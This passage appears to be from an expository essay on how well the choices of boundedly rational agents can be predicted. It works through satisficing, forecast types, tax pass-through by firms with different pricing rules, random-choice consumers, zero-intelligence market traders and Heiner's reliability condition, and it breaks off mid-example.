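# Predicting boundedly rational agents: what general tendencies can and cannot support

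## What bounded rationality is and what counts as predicting an agent

Bounded rationality is goal-directed choice by an agent with limited information, time and computing power. Someone looking for a flat, a firm setting a price and a chess player choosing a move all have fairly definite goals, but none of them can list every option, work out where each one leads and compare the results. They use shortcuts instead, which often work well enough. The American social scientist Herbert Simon proposed the idea in the 1950s as a correction to "economic man", the chooser in economic theory who has perfect information and calculates perfectly. Simon's idea has since spread through economics, psychology, biology, computer science and philosophy.

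Economic man does whatever best serves his goals, so an observer who knows his goals and situation can, in principle, work out what he will do. A boundedly rational agent may have the same goals in the same situation and act differently. How well an observer can predict such an agent depends on what the observer knows about how the agent decides, and on the kind of forecast the observer wants to make.

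### Economic man and his replacement

The standard account of economic man's choices is expected utility theory. Utility is a number that stands for how much an agent values an outcome. The expected utility of an option P is the average of the utilities u of its possible outcomes xᵢ, each weighted by its probability pᵢ:

V(P) = Σ pᵢ u(xᵢ)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* gives the example of a gamble with even chances of losing €10 and winning €20. If utility is simply money, that gamble is worth €5. A gamble that loses the €10 two times in three is worth nothing, so the agent prefers the first. In 1944, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that an agent whose preferences meet a few consistency conditions chooses as if it were maximising expected utility, the sum of the outcomes' utilities weighted by their probabilities. The agent must be able to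 rank any two gambles, and its rankings must not be circular. No outcome may be so good or so bad that no odds could make up for it. Mixing the same third gamble into two others must not change how the agent ranks them.

Besides these conditions, which seem mild, the theory assumes that an agent knows everything that follows logically from what it already knows. The statistician Leonard Savage noted in the 1960s that a person who has to bet on a remote digit of π would have to compute the digit to comply fully with the theory, even if the computation cost more than the prize.

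In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon called the ideal "global rationality" and listed what it requires. The agent must attach a value to every possible outcome, rank all the outcomes consistently, and know either what each option will lead to or the exact probabilities of its possible outcomes. Simon knew of no evidence that people perform these computations in choices of any complexity. He proposed a kind of rationality that fits the information and computing capacity organisms actually have, and he treated some of the constraints on choice as limits of the agent itself.

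Simon's main simplification was to let the agent sort outcomes into two grades, satisfactory and unsatisfactory, divided by an aspiration level, the value at which the agent counts an option as good enough. An agent that satisfices searches until an option meets its aspiration level and then takes it. This can make the search much shorter. Simon tried a search of this kind on two chess positions in which the next sixteen moves could be played in about 10²⁴ legal ways, and he needed to examine fewer than a hundred lines of play in each. The terms came slightly later than the idea. Barros, in *Herbert A. Simon and the concept of rationality*, dates "satisficing" to 1956 and the first printed use of "bounded rationality" to 1957.

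An agent's aspiration level also rises when satisfactory options are easy to find and falls when the agent keeps failing to find them. A persistent agent may widen its search instead of lowering its standard. Simon based all this on what he called casual empiricism, and he left open how often and in what circumstances people choose this way.

### Three offers for a house

Simon illustrated satisficing with the sale of a house, and a small version of his example shows how satisficing affects prediction. A seller receives three offers, worth 70, 82 and 95, and must accept or refuse each one before seeing the next. The seller's aspiration level is 80. If the offers arrive in increasing order, the seller refuses 70, accepts 82 and never sees the offer of 95. If they arrive in decreasing order, the seller accepts 95 at once. The seller wants a good price and has the same three potential buyers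 in both cases, so an observer who knows only that much cannot tell which buyer will get the house.

An observer who knows the seller's aspiration level, but regards all six orders of arrival as equally likely, can still make forecasts. The table shows what the seller takes at different aspiration levels and what this observer can forecast. The level stays fixed throughout.

| Aspiration level | Offers arrive 70, 82, 95 | Offers arrive 95, 82, 70 | Forecast without the order |
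|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | takes 70 | takes 95 | each offer has one chance in three |
| 80 | takes 82 | takes 95 | 82 or 95 with even chances, never 70 |
| 90 | takes 95 | takes 95 | 95 |
| 100 | no sale | no sale | no sale |

At a level of 90 or 100, the order doesn't affect the outcome, so the observer can predict it. At 80, the observer can rule out one buyer and give odds on the other two. The observer can also use the table to forecast that the average accepted price will rise from about 82.3 to 88.5 to 95 as the level rises from 60 to 80 to 90.

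How well an observer can predict a choice depends on what determines the order in which the options appear. In a house sale, the market determines it, and an observer can watch the buyers arrive. Simon contrasted this with a chess player who has several ways to force checkmate and usually plays the first one found without looking for others. The order in which the possibilities come to mind depends on the player's thinking. Simon had no theory of this, so he judged the particular move very hard to predict, even though everyone at the board knows the player's goal.

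One could try to turn satisficing back into maximising by calculating the best acceptance price, as Simon did in an appendix. A seller who knows the odds of every future offer should accept an offer today only if it exceeds the price they can expect by waiting. Suppose each day brings one offer, equally likely to be 70, 82 or 95, and the house must be sold by a fixed date. On the last day the seller should accept any offer, so the expected price is about 82.3. The day before, the seller should therefore accept only 95. That policy raises the expected price to about 86.6, which becomes the acceptance price one day earlier, and the same calculation gives the price for each day before that. An observer who knew the odds could calculate these prices without knowing anything about the seller's habits.

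But this calculation requires nearly complete information about offers that nobody has made yet. Simon's sellers start with a high price and adjust it in response to the offers they receive until they accept one. The final price depends on how high the first price was and how fast the seller lowered it, and neither follows from wanting a good price.

### Substantive and procedural rationality

Two decades later, Simon named the two ways of looking at a choice in *From substantive to procedural rationality* (1976). Substantive rationality is choosing what best serves given goals under given conditions, however the agent arrives at the choice. Procedural rationality is choosing by an appropriate process of deliberation.

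Simon's example of substantive rationality is the problem of finding the cheapest combination of foods that supplies set amounts of protein, vitamins and minerals and keeps calories within limits. Given the prices and the contents of the foods, the problem has one correct answer. Anyone who assumes that a shopper is substantively rational and wants the cheapest adequate diet can compute what the shopper will buy without studying the shopper. In Simon's account, classical economists could do without psychology because they assumed the agent's goal and calculated the behavior from that goal and the agent's surroundings.

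The approach fails when nobody can find the best answer in reasonable time. In the travelling-salesman problem, the task is to find the shortest round trip through a set of cities. Twenty cities already allow some 60 million billion round trips, and checking them one by one soon becomes impractical. A planner therefore uses a quick method that finds a good route. Two planners with the same map and goal can choose different routes because they use different sensible methods, so an observer has to know a planner's method to predict its route.

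A boundedly rational agent can still be predicted from its goals when the problem is easy for it. Simon remarked that it is easy to predict which coin someone will take if offered either a quarter or a dime. Any sane procedure for choosing gives the same answer here. Conlisk (1996) argues in the survey *Why Bounded Rationality?* for putting bounds on rationality into economic models, but also grants that assuming unbounded rationality works well in many contexts.

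For harder problems, Simon wrote that we cannot expect to predict what a mind will do unless we know what information it has, how it prefers to represent the problem and what algorithms are available to it. We learn none of this from the label "boundedly rational". Barros argues that Simon built the concept as the negation of global rationality, and that it owes much of its popularity to being so unspecific. Calling an agent boundedly rational rules out one method it might use but leaves many others possible.

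### Kinds of forecast

Simon's conclusion is right for one kind of prediction and too strong for others, as an experiment he described in the same paper makes clear. An experimenter shows people a random series of symbols, 70% X and 30% O, and pays them for each correct guess about the next one. The best policy is to always guess X, which is right 70% of the time. People almost never do this. They look for a pattern and try to extend it, so they guess X about as often as it appears. Their guesses are right only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3).

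An observer can make four kinds of forecast about one of these people. A point prediction names the one action the person will take. Without knowing which pattern the person currently believes in, the observer can do no better than to predict X every time and be wrong about three times in ten. A probability forecast gives each possible action a probability, here 70% for X and 30% for O, and is accurate over a long run of guesses. A directional prediction is about which way behaviour will move when conditions change. If the experimenter raises the share of Xs to 80%, the observer can expect more guesses of X. An exclusion rules out some action and leaves the others open. Unless the person is a game theorist, the observer can be fairly confident that they will not guess X two hundred times in a row.

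Forecasts also differ in whether they predict one act, one person's conduct over time, or the average of a population. These are easy to confuse because the same number can describe all three. If 70% of all the guesses in a room are X, everyone may guess X 70% of the time, or seven people in ten may always guess X while the rest always guess O. Watching someone for a minute would let an observer predict every guess that person will make in the second case, but would tell the observer almost nothing in the first.

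Research on human error seems best suited to supporting directional predictions. Conlisk reviews a large body of experiments and concludes that people's reasoning errors are typically systematic, meaning that they tend to go in the same direction. But that direction depends on the setting. Simon compared two lines of research on how people revise their estimates when they get new evidence. In experiments by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, people went by the new evidence and ignored the earlier odds. In experiments that Ward Edwards reviewed, people stuck to the earlier odds and revised too little. An observer who had learned the direction of error from one set would have predicted the wrong direction in the other. Conlisk thinks the size and nature of the errors vary systematically with incentives, experience and how much effort the thinking takes. If so, a directional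 prediction is safe only when the observer knows those conditions.

### Two senses of "general tendency"

People often say they cannot predict what an agent will do but know its general tendencies. "General tendencies" has two meanings, which support different forecasts.

In the sense worked out by the philosopher John Stuart Mill, a general tendency is the effect a cause would have if nothing counteracted it. In *Essays on Some Unsettled Questions of Political Economy* (1844), Mill wrote that people reasoning about human behavior often predict an actual result when they are entitled to predict only a tendency, which he described as "a power acting with a certain intensity in that direction". He gave an example in *A System of Logic*. If a body weighs three tons, an upward force of one ton won't lift it, but the force still acts in full, since a scale under the body would now show two tons.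 Mill therefore wanted all causal laws stated as tendencies, which hold even when the expected result doesn't occur.

Mill thought economics was a science of this type. Economists imagine people who want wealth, dislike labour and like to enjoy expensive things now, and work out what such people would do. An actual labourer may turn down a better-paid job in another town out of attachment to home. That attachment is a "disturbing cause", with regularities of its own, and an economist who knows of it can allow for it. Uncertainty remains because economists can never be quite sure they have found every such cause in the case at hand.

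In the second sense, a general tendency is a frequency, meaning what most agents do most of the time, and it can point the opposite way from the causal tendency. If a city puts a toll on one of its two bridges, the toll tends to push every driver who would have to pay it towards the free bridge. Yet nine drivers in ten may still use the toll bridge because it is closer, and in this second sense drivers in the city tend to take the toll bridge. The causal tendency supports the prediction that some drivers will switch if the toll doubles and nothing else changes, but not a prediction of how many. The frequency supports a forecast that a driver has a nine in ten chance of taking the toll bridge, provided the observer knows nothing else about that driver. The figure no longer applies once the observer learns that the driver lives beside the free bridge, and it may not hold if the toll doubles.

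Frequencies predict crowds better than individuals. Later in the same treatise, Mill compared the study of human nature to the study of tides. The pull of the sun and moon accounts for most of a tide, while wind and the shape of the seabed shift it by amounts nobody could fully calculate. He argued that, similarly, causes common to everyone outweigh individual quirks in much of what matters socially, so what is only probable of a person picked at random becomes certain of the conduct of masses. This certainty requires that people's quirks be independent of one another, a condition Mill did not dwell on there. If ten thousand drivers hear the same mistaken traffic report, their errors add up instead of cancelling out.

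The economist Friedrich Hayek was more doubtful about averages. In his Nobel lecture, *The Pretence of Knowledge*, Hayek (1974) argued that outcomes in markets and other social structures depend on how the individual elements are connected as well as on how many there are of each sort, so statistics about the elements cannot replace facts about each one. Since nobody can collect all those facts, we can make only "pattern predictions", which forecast general features of the whole and leave the particulars open. His example was a ball game between players of about equal skill. Predicting the result would require knowing the state of each player's attention, perceptions and muscles at every moment. A spectator who knows the rules of various games can still soon recognise which one is being played, and will then know what kinds of action to expect, though much of that knowledge is about what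 kinds not to expect.

Hayek insisted that such predictions are still testable. His own explanation of unemployment, which blamed distorted relative wages and prices, could not give a figure for any particular wage, but he held that it would be refuted if a general rise in wages, with the money supply constant, failed to produce unemployment. He also believed that the obstacle was missing data, and that a computer could fill in the equations if given all the particular facts. But *Lesser Degrees of Explanation*, a later study of his method, draws the implication that the theory itself may be incomplete, in which case even a full set of data would not yield the particulars.

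### Players and noisy choosers

Even substantive rationality does not yield a prediction when one agent's best act depends on what another will do. Simon called this the "permanent and ineradicable scandal of economic theory." When a few producers share a market, none can find its most profitable output without assuming something about the others.

Game theorists usually start from the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player gains by changing only their own. Everybody driving on the left is an equilibrium, because nobody gains by switching sides alone, and so is everybody driving on the right. An observer who knows that drivers want to avoid collisions and are in equilibrium still doesn't know which side they drive on.

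Other games have no equilibrium in definite acts. A footballer taking a penalty shoots left or right while the goalkeeper dives left or right. Suppose the keeper saves the shot if, and only if, they guess the side correctly. For any pair of choices, one player would have done better by switching sides. The only equilibrium is in mixed strategies, which pick among actions at random with set probabilities. Here, each player chooses each side half the time. The kicker then scores half the time whichever way they shoot, so wanting to score gives them no reason to prefer either side. Even though both players are fully rational by the theory's standard, it gives only a probability of one half for each side and no point prediction.

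A limited agent may be hard to predict for a different reason, which is that it sometimes takes the worse option. The logit choice rule is a simple model of this, in which an agent chooses better options more often, but not always:

P(a) = exp(λu(a)) / Σ exp(λu(b))

P(a) is the probability that the agent chooses option a, u(a) is the utility of that option, and the sum in the denominator runs over all options b, including a. The number λ (lambda) measures how sharply the agent responds to differences in utility. At λ = 0, the agent ignores these differences and is equally likely to choose any option. If the agent chooses between two options with utilities 1 and 0, it picks the better one with probability e/(e + 1), about 73%, at λ = 1. At λ = 5 the probability is about 99%, and as λ grows without limit the agent's behaviour approaches that of a maximiser.

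The rule supports every kind of forecast except a firm exclusion. The directional prediction is that improving an option makes the agent more likely to choose it. At λ = 1, an observer who predicts that an agent will choose the better option next will be wrong more than one time in four. But if ten thousand such agents choose independently, about 7,300 will take the better option, and the total will rarely differ from that figure by more than a hundred. The rule cannot firmly exclude any option because it gives every option a probability above zero. Even at λ = 5, the agent chooses the worse option about once in 150 choices.

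The agent's goals determine the utilities but do not determine λ, so none of these figures follows from the goals alone. Researchers estimate λ from choices people have already made. An estimate from easy, familiar choices may be too high for hard ones, where the same people with the same goals make more mistakes.

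## How firms and buyers respond to a tax or a price rise

Economists routinely forecast how firms will change their prices after a new sales tax, usually without visiting any of the firms. Simon (1996), in *The Sciences of the Artificial*, explained why this can work. Anything that serves a purpose has an inner environment, which is its parts and how they fit together, and an outer environment, which is its surroundings. When the two suit each other, an observer can often predict behaviour from the purpose and the surroundings alone. For example, someone looking at a snowy landscape can predict that many of the animals there have white fur, knowing little more than that the animals are often hostile to one another, rely on sight and have adapted to where they live.

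A firm's outer environment includes the price customers will pay and the cost of production. Simon put the boundary at the entrepreneur's skin, so even the factory is part of the outer environment. An observer who knows only that a firm maximises profit can often work out how a sales tax will change its prices, with almost no assumptions about how the firm makes decisions.

But every inner environment has limits, and under strain these "show through", in Simon's phrase. An observer who watches a motor reverse on command learns only what its operator wants, and learns about the motor itself only when the operator demands a faster reversal than it can manage. Simon thought the limits of real firms often showed in this way, because firms can only guess roughly how sales vary with price and also have to choose products, quality and production schedules.

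### Three firms and a tax

Suppose three firms make the same product, and each is the only seller in its own town. To sell Q units a day, a firm must charge a price of P = 100 − Q. Each unit costs 20 to make. All three firms charge 60, sell 40 units and earn a profit of 1,600 a day. The government then imposes a tax of 10 per unit, which raises the unit cost to 30.

One firm maximises profit. Its profit is now (P − 30)(100 − P), which equals 1,225 − (P − 65)², so it charges 65. Another firm always adds a fixed margin of 40 to its unit cost, so it charges 70. The last firm satisfices, and its aspiration level is a profit of 1,000. It still earns 1,200 at the old price, so it keeps that price.

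| Firm | Price before tax | Price after tax | Units sold after tax | Profit after tax | Tax paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximiser | 60 | 65 | 35 | 1,225 | 350 |
| Fixed margin of 40 | 60 | 70 | 30 | 1,200 | 300 |
| Satisficer | 60 | 60 | 40 | 1,200 | 400 |

All three procedures led to a price of 60 before the tax, so years of price records from that period would not help an observer tell these firms apart if neither costs nor demand changed.

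The observer can still make a directional prediction, and for the maximiser can do so without knowing the demand curve. The firm's old output was at least as profitable as its new output before the tax, and the new output is at least as profitable as the old one after it. Only the tax bill has changed, and it is larger for a larger output, so the new output cannot be larger than the old one. If customers buy less at higher prices, the firm has therefore not cut its price. The other two firms don't cut theirs either.

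The size of the change is much harder to predict, even for a firm known to maximise. At a price of 60, a 1% increase loses the firm about 1.5% of its sales. With the demand curve above, customers become more sensitive as the price rises, and the best price after the tax is 65. If they were equally sensitive at every price, the best price would always be three times the unit cost, which is still 60 before the tax but 90 after it. An observer can't choose between 65 and 90 without knowing how customers would react to prices they may never have seen.

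The satisficer's response depends on its aspiration level. It keeps its price at 60 for any tax up to 15, where it earns exactly 1,000. At a tax of 16 it would earn only 960, so it starts to search. If it raises its price by 1 at a time, it stops at 64, where it earns 1,008, although a price of 68 would earn it 1,024. At a tax of 20, no price yields more than 900, and the firm has to cut its costs or accept a lower profit. Several small tax rises could leave its price unchanged before another small rise led it to charge more.

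### Mark-up pricing and the "as if" defence

Fixed margins are plausible. In *Price Theory and Business Behaviour* (1939), the Oxford economists Robert Hall and Charles Hitch reported interviews with 38 business people about how they set prices. Most said they worked out the full average cost of a unit and added something for profit, and they were vague about how sales would respond to a different price. Many were reluctant to change their price on their own because they expected competitors to match a cut but not a rise. A more common reason to raise prices was a cost increase across the whole industry, and a sales tax is such an increase.

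In *On the Behavioral and Rational Foundations of Economic Dynamics*, Simon (1983) also described marking up costs as the usual way firms set prices. He wrote that when unsold goods pile up, firms adjust production more often than prices, at least at first, and that different people often make the two decisions. He based this on the experience of management researchers inside firms and thought that systematic sampling would confirm it.

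Knowing that a firm marks up its costs is not enough to predict its price. Suppose a tax raises unit cost from 20 to 30. A firm that adds 40 to its unit cost and a firm that triples it would both charge 60 before the tax, but afterwards the first would charge 70 and the second 90. Tripling can also give the profit-maximising price if customers are equally sensitive to price changes at every price. When it does, an economist who assumes that the firm maximises profit will predict its prices correctly, even if the firm knows nothing about demand.

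The economist Milton Friedman based a general defence of economic theory on this possibility. In *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (1953), he argued that economists should judge a theory by its predictions, however unrealistic its assumptions. An expert billiards player makes shots as if he had worked out the physics, though he hasn't. Friedman thought firms similarly behave as if they had calculated how to make the most profit, because firms whose habits leave them far short of it tend to go out of business.

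Simon believed that the gap between a satisfactory choice and the best one matters a great deal. He described Friedman as perhaps the most vocal of the many economists who consider it unimportant. In the tax example, a firm whose price is 5 away from the best one loses only 25 of a possible 1,225 in profit, or about 2%, so competition would put little pressure on it to change. The gap in prices is much larger. The satisficer's customers pay none of the tax, the maximiser's pay half and the fixed-margin firm's pay all of it. Competition can therefore keep profits close to the maximum while leaving prices, which are what the forecast is about, some way from the profit-maximising level.

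A good record of predictions may not show which theory is right either. Simon argued in 1983 that almost any theory that reproduces the broad facts of economic growth and business cycles can also fit the economy-wide statistics very closely. Theories that fit equally well still lead to different predictions once the structure of the economy changes. He concluded that economists would have to study how firms and consumers actually make decisions. A researcher could ask each of the three firms how it arrived at 60.

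### Buyers who choose at random

Simon also asked whether perfect rationality leads to any confirmed prediction about totals that bounded rationality doesn't. *Decision making in Economics* (2020) recounts his answer for the most familiar candidate, the rule that people buy less of something when its price rises. The economist Gary Becker had shown in *Irrational Behavior and Economic Theory* (1962) that this rule does not depend on people being rational.

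*Becker random behavior and the as-if defense of rational choice theory* describes Becker's model, in which consumers choose at random, with equal probability, among all the combinations of goods that use up their income. Suppose each household spends an income of 100 on bread and cloth, which each cost 1 per unit. A household may buy any amount of bread from 0 to 100 units, and the average is 50. If the price of bread rises to 2, a household can buy at most 50 units, and the average falls to 25.

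An observer cannot predict what any one household will buy. A household that bought 10 units of bread before the price rise may buy 45 after it. If each household makes a fresh random choice, one in four will buy more bread than before. But if ten thousand households choose independently, their average purchase will almost certainly be between 24.5 and 25.5 units. The observer can also rule out any purchase of more than 50 units, which the logit rule never allowed, because no household has enough income to pay for it.

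The choices needn't be equally likely. Peck (2006) lets each household spend a random share of its income on a good. If the average share is a, the average amount bought is

a × income / price

The average quantity bought falls as the price rises, provided that a, the share of income spent on the good, stays the same. A panic could change that share. If bread goes from 1 to 1.20 and frightened households raise the share of income they spend on it from 50% to 70%, their average purchase rises from 50 units to about 58.

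Average bread purchases fall from 50 to 25 partly because the households have become poorer. Economists remove this effect by imagining that buyers get enough extra income to afford what they bought before. The average household bought 50 units of each good, and together these now cost 150. With an income of 150, random households can buy up to 75 units of bread and buy 37.5 on average, which is still a quarter less than the original 50.

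Becker also considered households that ignore prices and try to repeat their earlier purchases, as Peck (2004) explains. With an income of 150, a household that bought 30 units of bread and 70 of cloth can do so again, because they now cost 130. A household that bought 80 units of bread and 20 of cloth would need 180. It can now buy at most 75 units of bread, even if it buys no cloth. Average bread purchases fall because the households that bought the most bread can no longer afford as much.

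Bhandari (2026), in *Choice at Finite Capacity*, obtains a similar result for buyers who pay some attention to value. The probability that such a buyer chooses a combination x, out of those the buyer can afford, is

q(x) = p₀(x) exp(βU(x)) / Z

This is the logit rule with habits added. U(x) is the value of the combination, and p₀(x) is how likely the buyer would be to choose it from habit alone. The number β measures how much information the buyer can process, and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Bhandari derives a formula for how average purchases respond to prices after compensation:

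S = −βmΣ

Here m is the value to the buyer of a little extra wealth, and Σ contains the variances and covariances of the buyer's purchases. For a single good, a small price rise changes average purchases by −βm times the variance of those purchases. A variance cannot be negative, so average purchases cannot rise as long as the buyer would benefit from a larger budget. The derivation works for any U, including one that doesn't represent consistent preferences. As β grows, the formula approaches the standard one for a perfectly rational consumer.

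These results weaken one use of Friedman's defence. If rational, random and habit-bound buyers all buy less when the price rises, a correct prediction that buyers will buy less is no evidence that they are rational. The prediction is safer, though, because it holds even if the economist is wrong about how people choose.

### Markets with random traders

Becker's households take prices as given, but somebody has to set them. An article on the economics website Econlib reports that the economist Israel Kirzner objected in 1962 that a market can reach a price at which supply equals demand only if at least some people in it act purposefully.

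Gode and Sunder (1993) tested how purposeful traders must be for a market to work by replacing human traders with computer programs that name random prices, in *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*. Ladley (2012) describes the design in *Zero intelligence in economics and finance*. Twelve traders were split into buyers and sellers of an unnamed good. Each buyer had a private value for each unit, and each seller had a private cost. Buyers called out bids and sellers called out offers, and whenever a bid met or exceeded an offer, a trade took place at whichever price came first.

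The simplest programs picked any whole number from 1 to 200. Others also picked at random but never named a price at which they would lose money. A buyer with a value of 90, for example, never bid more than 90. Gode and Sunder compared both kinds with business students in five markets with different supply and demand. They measured efficiency, meaning the total gains from trade as a percentage of the largest gains possible. *An Investigation Report on Auction Mechanism Design* (2009) reproduces their figures:

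| Market | Random traders, losses allowed | Random traders, no losses | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0 | 99.9 | 99.7 |
| 2 | 90.0 | 99.2 | 99.1 |
| 3 | 76.7 | 99.0 | 100.0 |
| 4 | 48.8 | 98.2 | 99.1 |
| 5 | 86.0 | 97.1 | 90.2 |

The random traders that avoided losses did about as well as the students in four markets and better in the fifth. Under the no-loss rule, a trade can happen only if the buyer values the unit at least as much as it costs the seller, so no trade destroys value. The auction then favours the buyers who value the good most, because they can bid higher. Some waste remains when a buyer gets a unit that another buyer values more. Sunder (2022), in *The Importance of Structural Rationality*, reports that this kind of waste can reduce expected efficiency to about 80% in a simplified version of the market.

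An observer of such a market could forecast the total gains closely without being able to say who would trade with whom. Prices are harder to forecast. Gode and Sunder reported that prices in their no-loss markets approached the level at which supply equals demand. But *Zero is Not Enough* (Cliff and Bruten, 1997) showed that the average price can be well away from that level when supply and demand are asymmetric. According to *Adaptive-Aggressive Traders Don't Dominate* (2019), Gode and Sunder's five markets happened to have supply and demand curves for which random trading centres on that level.

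The problem appears in a market where every seller has the same cost, say 50, and sellers have more units than buyers want. Competition should drive the price down to 50. Random sellers who avoid losses never ask for less than 50 and nearly always ask for more, so the average price must exceed 50. *A single-item continuous double auction game* (2012) defends Gode and Sunder, citing work by Othman that found a mistake in the analysis behind Cliff and Bruten's critique. Such a mistake would not affect this example, which follows directly from the no-loss rule.

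Even where random traders' average price is right, their individual prices vary far more than people's do. In *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, Gjerstad and Shachat found that the median standard deviation of prices within trading periods was 8.53 for random traders, 1.70 for people, and 1.74 for programs that learned from earlier bids and trades which offers others were likely to accept. Simon had cited Gode and Sunder's work as evidence that markets of "stupid" traders approach equilibrium almost as fast as markets of rational ones, but the efficiency figures support that claim better than the prices do.

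Gjerstad and Shachat also dispute Gode and Sunder's treatment of the no-loss rule. Gode and Sunder considered it a budget constraint imposed by the market, and concluded that efficiency came largely from the market's structure. But a real buyer who values something at 90 may well have 200 to spend, and no market organiser would know or care if they overpaid. The critics seem right that the refusal to overpay comes from the buyer, which makes the random traders different from Becker's households, which could not spend money they didn't have. The market's rules matter too. *Allocative Efficiency and Traders' Protection Under Zero Intelligence Behavior* replicated the original results and found that they depended crucially on a previously unnoticed detail of the trading procedure.

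### Rational buyers and market demand

Although random buyers can produce orderly market demand, rationality alone guarantees very little about it, as the economists Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu proved in the 1970s. Their theorem concerns excess demand, which is the amount of each good that people want minus the amount available. *Second-Order, Dissipative Tâtonnement* (2011) lists three conditions that excess demand has to meet. It changes without jumps as prices change. It stays the same if all prices double. And at any set of prices, the total value of what people want equals the total value of what they have to sell. By the theorem, any pattern that meets these conditions could come from a population of rational consumers.

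Such a pattern can include people wanting more of a good when its price rises. In a market with equal numbers of farmers and weavers, each farmer owns 100 sacks of wheat and each weaver owns 100 bolts of cloth. Farmers want two sacks of wheat for every bolt of cloth, and weavers want two bolts for every sack. Cloth always costs 1. If wheat also costs 1, each farmer keeps about 66.7 sacks and each weaver buys about 33.3, so each pair wants exactly the 100 sacks it has. If the price of wheat doubles, each weaver buys only 25 sacks. But the farmers' wheat is now worth twice as much, and each farmer uses some of that added wealth to keep 80 sacks. Each pair now wants 105 sacks but still has only 100, so the price would tend to rise further.

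Limiting the kinds of preferences people can have does not necessarily make prices predictable. *Recent Advances on Uniqueness of Competitive Equilibrium* (2024) notes that Mantel proved a version of the theorem for consumers who, at given prices, divide their spending in the same proportions however rich they are, as these farmers and weavers do. It also cites an economy of two goods and two consumers in which supply equals demand at three different prices. An observer who knew only that both consumers were rational could not tell which of the three to expect. *Walrasian equilibria are almost always finite in number* (2025) shows, however, that the theorem doesn't extend in the obvious way to the full range of positive prices.

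If the farmers and weavers chose at random as Becker's households do, demand for wheat would be easier to predict. On average, each would spend half their wealth on wheat. Farmers would keep 50 sacks at either price, and weavers would go from 50 sacks to 25 when the price doubled, so total demand per pair would fall from 100 sacks to 75. In a real market, an observer can't forecast even the direction of the change without knowing who owns the wheat and what its owners do when they become richer.

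## Agents that follow simple rules because they judge unreliably

Becker's random households behave regularly only on average. In *The Origin of Predictable Behavior* (1983), the economist Ronald Heiner argued that a single agent can also behave regularly, because its competence falls short of the difficulty of its problem. As *Anchoring Distributed Agency* (2018) explains his argument, when this gap is large, an agent generally does better over time by following simple rules than by trying to optimise fully.

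Heiner thought the perfect optimisers of economic theory would be hard to predict. According to Living Economics' *The Origin of Predictable Behavior*, a summary of his article, perfectly informed agents would respond to every disturbance, so an observer would struggle to find a pattern. An agent that often misreads its situation has a reason to ignore most disturbances and keep behaving the same way.

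### The reliability condition

Suppose a driver takes the main road to work but can turn off onto a back road. The main road is jammed one morning in ten, and the back road then saves 10 minutes. On other mornings, the back road takes 5 minutes longer. The driver has to decide from a glance at the traffic, and turns off on 80% of the jammed mornings but also on 30% of the others.

Over 100 mornings, the driver takes the back road on 8 of the 10 jammed mornings and saves 80 minutes. The driver also takes it on 27 of the other 90 and loses 135 minutes. Never using the back road would save the driver 55 minutes overall, even though it means sitting in every jam.

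Heiner's reliability condition generalises the example. Let p be the chance that an action is right, r the chance that the agent takes it when it is right, and w the chance that the agent takes it when it is wrong. The gain from taking it at the right time is g, and the loss from taking it at the wrong time is l. The agent benefits from allowing itself the action only if the expected gain exceeds the expected loss:

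p r g > (1 − p) w l

Dividing both sides by p, w and g gives:

r/w > (l/g) × (1 − p)/p

In *Coherence and Flexibility*, Langlois (1986) explains that the left side, the "reliability ratio", reflects the agent's competence, and that the right side, the "tolerance limit", is the lowest ratio at which the action does more good than harm. The driver's ratio is 0.8/0.3, or about 2.7. This is below the limit of (5/10) × (0.9/0.1), or 4.5, so the driver should never turn off.

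The limit rises quickly as the right occasions become rarer. If the main road were jammed on one morning in a hundred, the driver would need a ratio of 49.5. An unreliable agent therefore does best with a small repertoire of actions suited to common situations. Living Economics lists behaviour that fits this account, for example that people respond slowly to infrequent shocks and that business people fail to ignore money they have already spent.

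### How regular an optimiser looks

The table compares this driver with one who always judges the traffic correctly and one who judges it just as unreliably but keeps to the main road. One observer knows only how often each driver turns off the main road, while another also knows each morning which road is faster. Each forecasts the road the driver is more likely to take, given what that observer knows.

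| Driver | Mornings on the back road, out of 100 | Correct forecasts without traffic news | Correct forecasts with traffic news | Minutes saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges perfectly | 10 | 90 | 100 | 100 |
| Judges unreliably and acts on it | 35 | 65 | 71 | −55 |
| Judges unreliably and keeps to the main road | 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

Both observers can perfectly predict the driver who keeps to the main road, but the driver who judges perfectly looks irregular only to the observer who lacks the traffic news. Heiner's contrast between optimisers and rule-followers therefore depends on the observer knowing less than the optimiser. An economist watching a business often does know less, but someone watching a person choose between a quarter and a dime does not.

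A driver with unreliable judgement is also harder to predict unless they adopt the rule. The reliability condition gives the driver a reason to adopt it, but the driver may not know r and w, since someone who turns off rarely finds out how the main road was moving. Langlois suggests that selection could lead agents to follow rules instead, because agents whose repertoires are too large do worse and then lose resources or copy their more successful rivals. He adds that the usual cautions about selection arguments apply. This driver loses about half a minute a day, which may never be enough to change a habit.

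The driver could also use the back road better by turning off only when the queue reaches a certain bridge. If that happens on 30% of jammed mornings and 2% of the others, the reliability ratio is 15 and the back road saves about 21 minutes over 100 mornings. "Never turn off" was the best rule only for a driver judging by a glance, so an observer deriving a rule from an agent's unreliability has to know which signals the agent can use.

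An observer who has correctly identified an agent's rule may still fail to predict when the agent will drop it. As jams become more common, the driver who judges by a glance should still never turn off the main road when they occur on 15% of mornings. At about 16%, the driver should start to allow it, and will then turn off on about 38 mornings in 100. An observer could not have predicted this change from years of regular behaviour.

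Conventions raise the same difficulty. Langlois points out that a driver who follows the convention of keeping to the right can still move left to avoid an obstruction or to drive in England. The convention makes the driver's behavior more regular without removing the other options.

### Whether uncertainty makes behaviour more predictable

Heiner also argued that agents become more predictable as their surroundings grow more uncertain, because fewer actions then meet the reliability condition. Langlois and Miceli (1991) examined this claim with a small model in *Uncertainty, Flexibility, and the Origin of Predictable Behavior*. A street vendor who stocks up each evening for the next day can illustrate the model. Ice cream earns 3 on a sunny day and umbrellas earn 3 on a rainy one, but neither earns anything in the wrong weather. Newspapers earn 2 in any weather.

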